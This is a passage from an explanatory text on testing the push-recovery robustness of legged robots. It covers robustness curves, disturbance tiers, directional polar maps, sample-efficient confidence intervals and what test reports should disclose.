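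Image recognition had the same problem earlier. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested four image classifiers trained to resist small image changes designed to cause errors. One classifier had the lowest error rate of the four (38%) at the smallest of three sizes of change, but the highest (92%) at the largest. Yet 12 of the 22 recent papers they checked had tested only one size. They recommend plotting the error rate across the full range of sizes, an approach from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019).

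Some of their curves bent at almost exactly the size used in training, which may mean that the classifier had learned to resist changes up to that limit and little more. A robot controller's performance could also drop sharply just above its cap, and passing a test at the cap would not reveal this.

Tiers are a compromise. They allow a different standard for each kind of disturbance, which a single cap does not, but each tier still has a boundary that developers can train to. In the aisle, the first tier could be bumps and trolleys, and the robot would have to stay upright in all but one of every 230 cases. The second could be shoves, with more falls allowed. The third could be attacks, where the tester mainly records how the robot falls and whom it might hit.

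The best option seems to be a full curve for each kind of disturbance, with tiers marked on it for the pass or fail decision. The plausible range should appear as a band, which for shoves in the warehouse would run from 76 to 126 N·s, depending on how quickly large shoves become rare. If two controllers' curves cross inside the band, the evidence doesn't support ranking them on shoves.

A curve should also show each push direction separately. The 80% threshold that Lee and colleagues report is an average over four directions, so a controller could pass with perfect recovery in three directions and only 24% in the fourth. *LocoWM* uses a better format, a polar map that plots the push's direction as the angle and its force as the distance from the centre. The robot in that paper coped best with sideways pushes, unlike the G1 in the tests by Li and colleagues, so testers can't assume that the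 same direction is always the weakest.

The main drawback of curves is that they take many trials on real hardware. Even with 30 runs at one disturbance size, a standard formula (Hoeffding's inequality) gives a margin of 25 percentage points either way. Chen and Weng use simulators to reduce the number of trials needed. Before each real trial, a set of simulators predicts the result, and the method places a notional bet on it. The better the predictions, the faster the confidence interval narrows, and it remains valid, though wide, when they are bad. With up to 30 trials, their intervals were about a third narrower than those of the methods they compared against. The tester can also stop at any point, which would invalidate many ordinary confidence intervals.

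### What a test report should disclose

Two laboratories can disagree about the right budget and still use each other's results if the reports contain enough detail. ASTM (2024) has proposed a practice for documenting disturbances in tests of mobile manipulators, which are robot arms on moving bases. For legged robots, a report should include at least the following:

- The robot's mass, height and centre of mass, its hardware and software versions, and the friction of the floor.
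- Every disturbance the adversary could use, with its impulse, duration, force profile, place, direction, timing and number. Liu gives much of this in one sentence, including the eight directions of the pushes and the 200 runs per condition.
- The origin of every limit, marked as measured, calculated or assumed, and the exceedance rate it stands for.
- The hours behind each field rate, how the robot detected contacts, the smallest contact it could detect, and what the analyst did with falls.
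- How the adversary searched, how many runs it had, and what it could see.
- The number of runs and falls at each size and in each direction, including sizes at which nothing happened.
- For pushes on a real robot, the instrument that measured them. If there was none, the report should say so, as McCrory and colleagues do.
- The definition of a fall, the date on which the tester fixed the budget, and any later changes.

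The last item matters because small changes in definition can change results. *Hold Before You Step* registered its comparisons before running them. Its first rule ended a run once the robot tilted by 0.35 radians (20°), which stopped some robots that were still standing. Replacing the rule changed 40 of 4,372 runs to recovered and 22 to failed, and it changed two of the paper's conclusions. The paper reports all of this, so readers can judge whether the new rule was fair.
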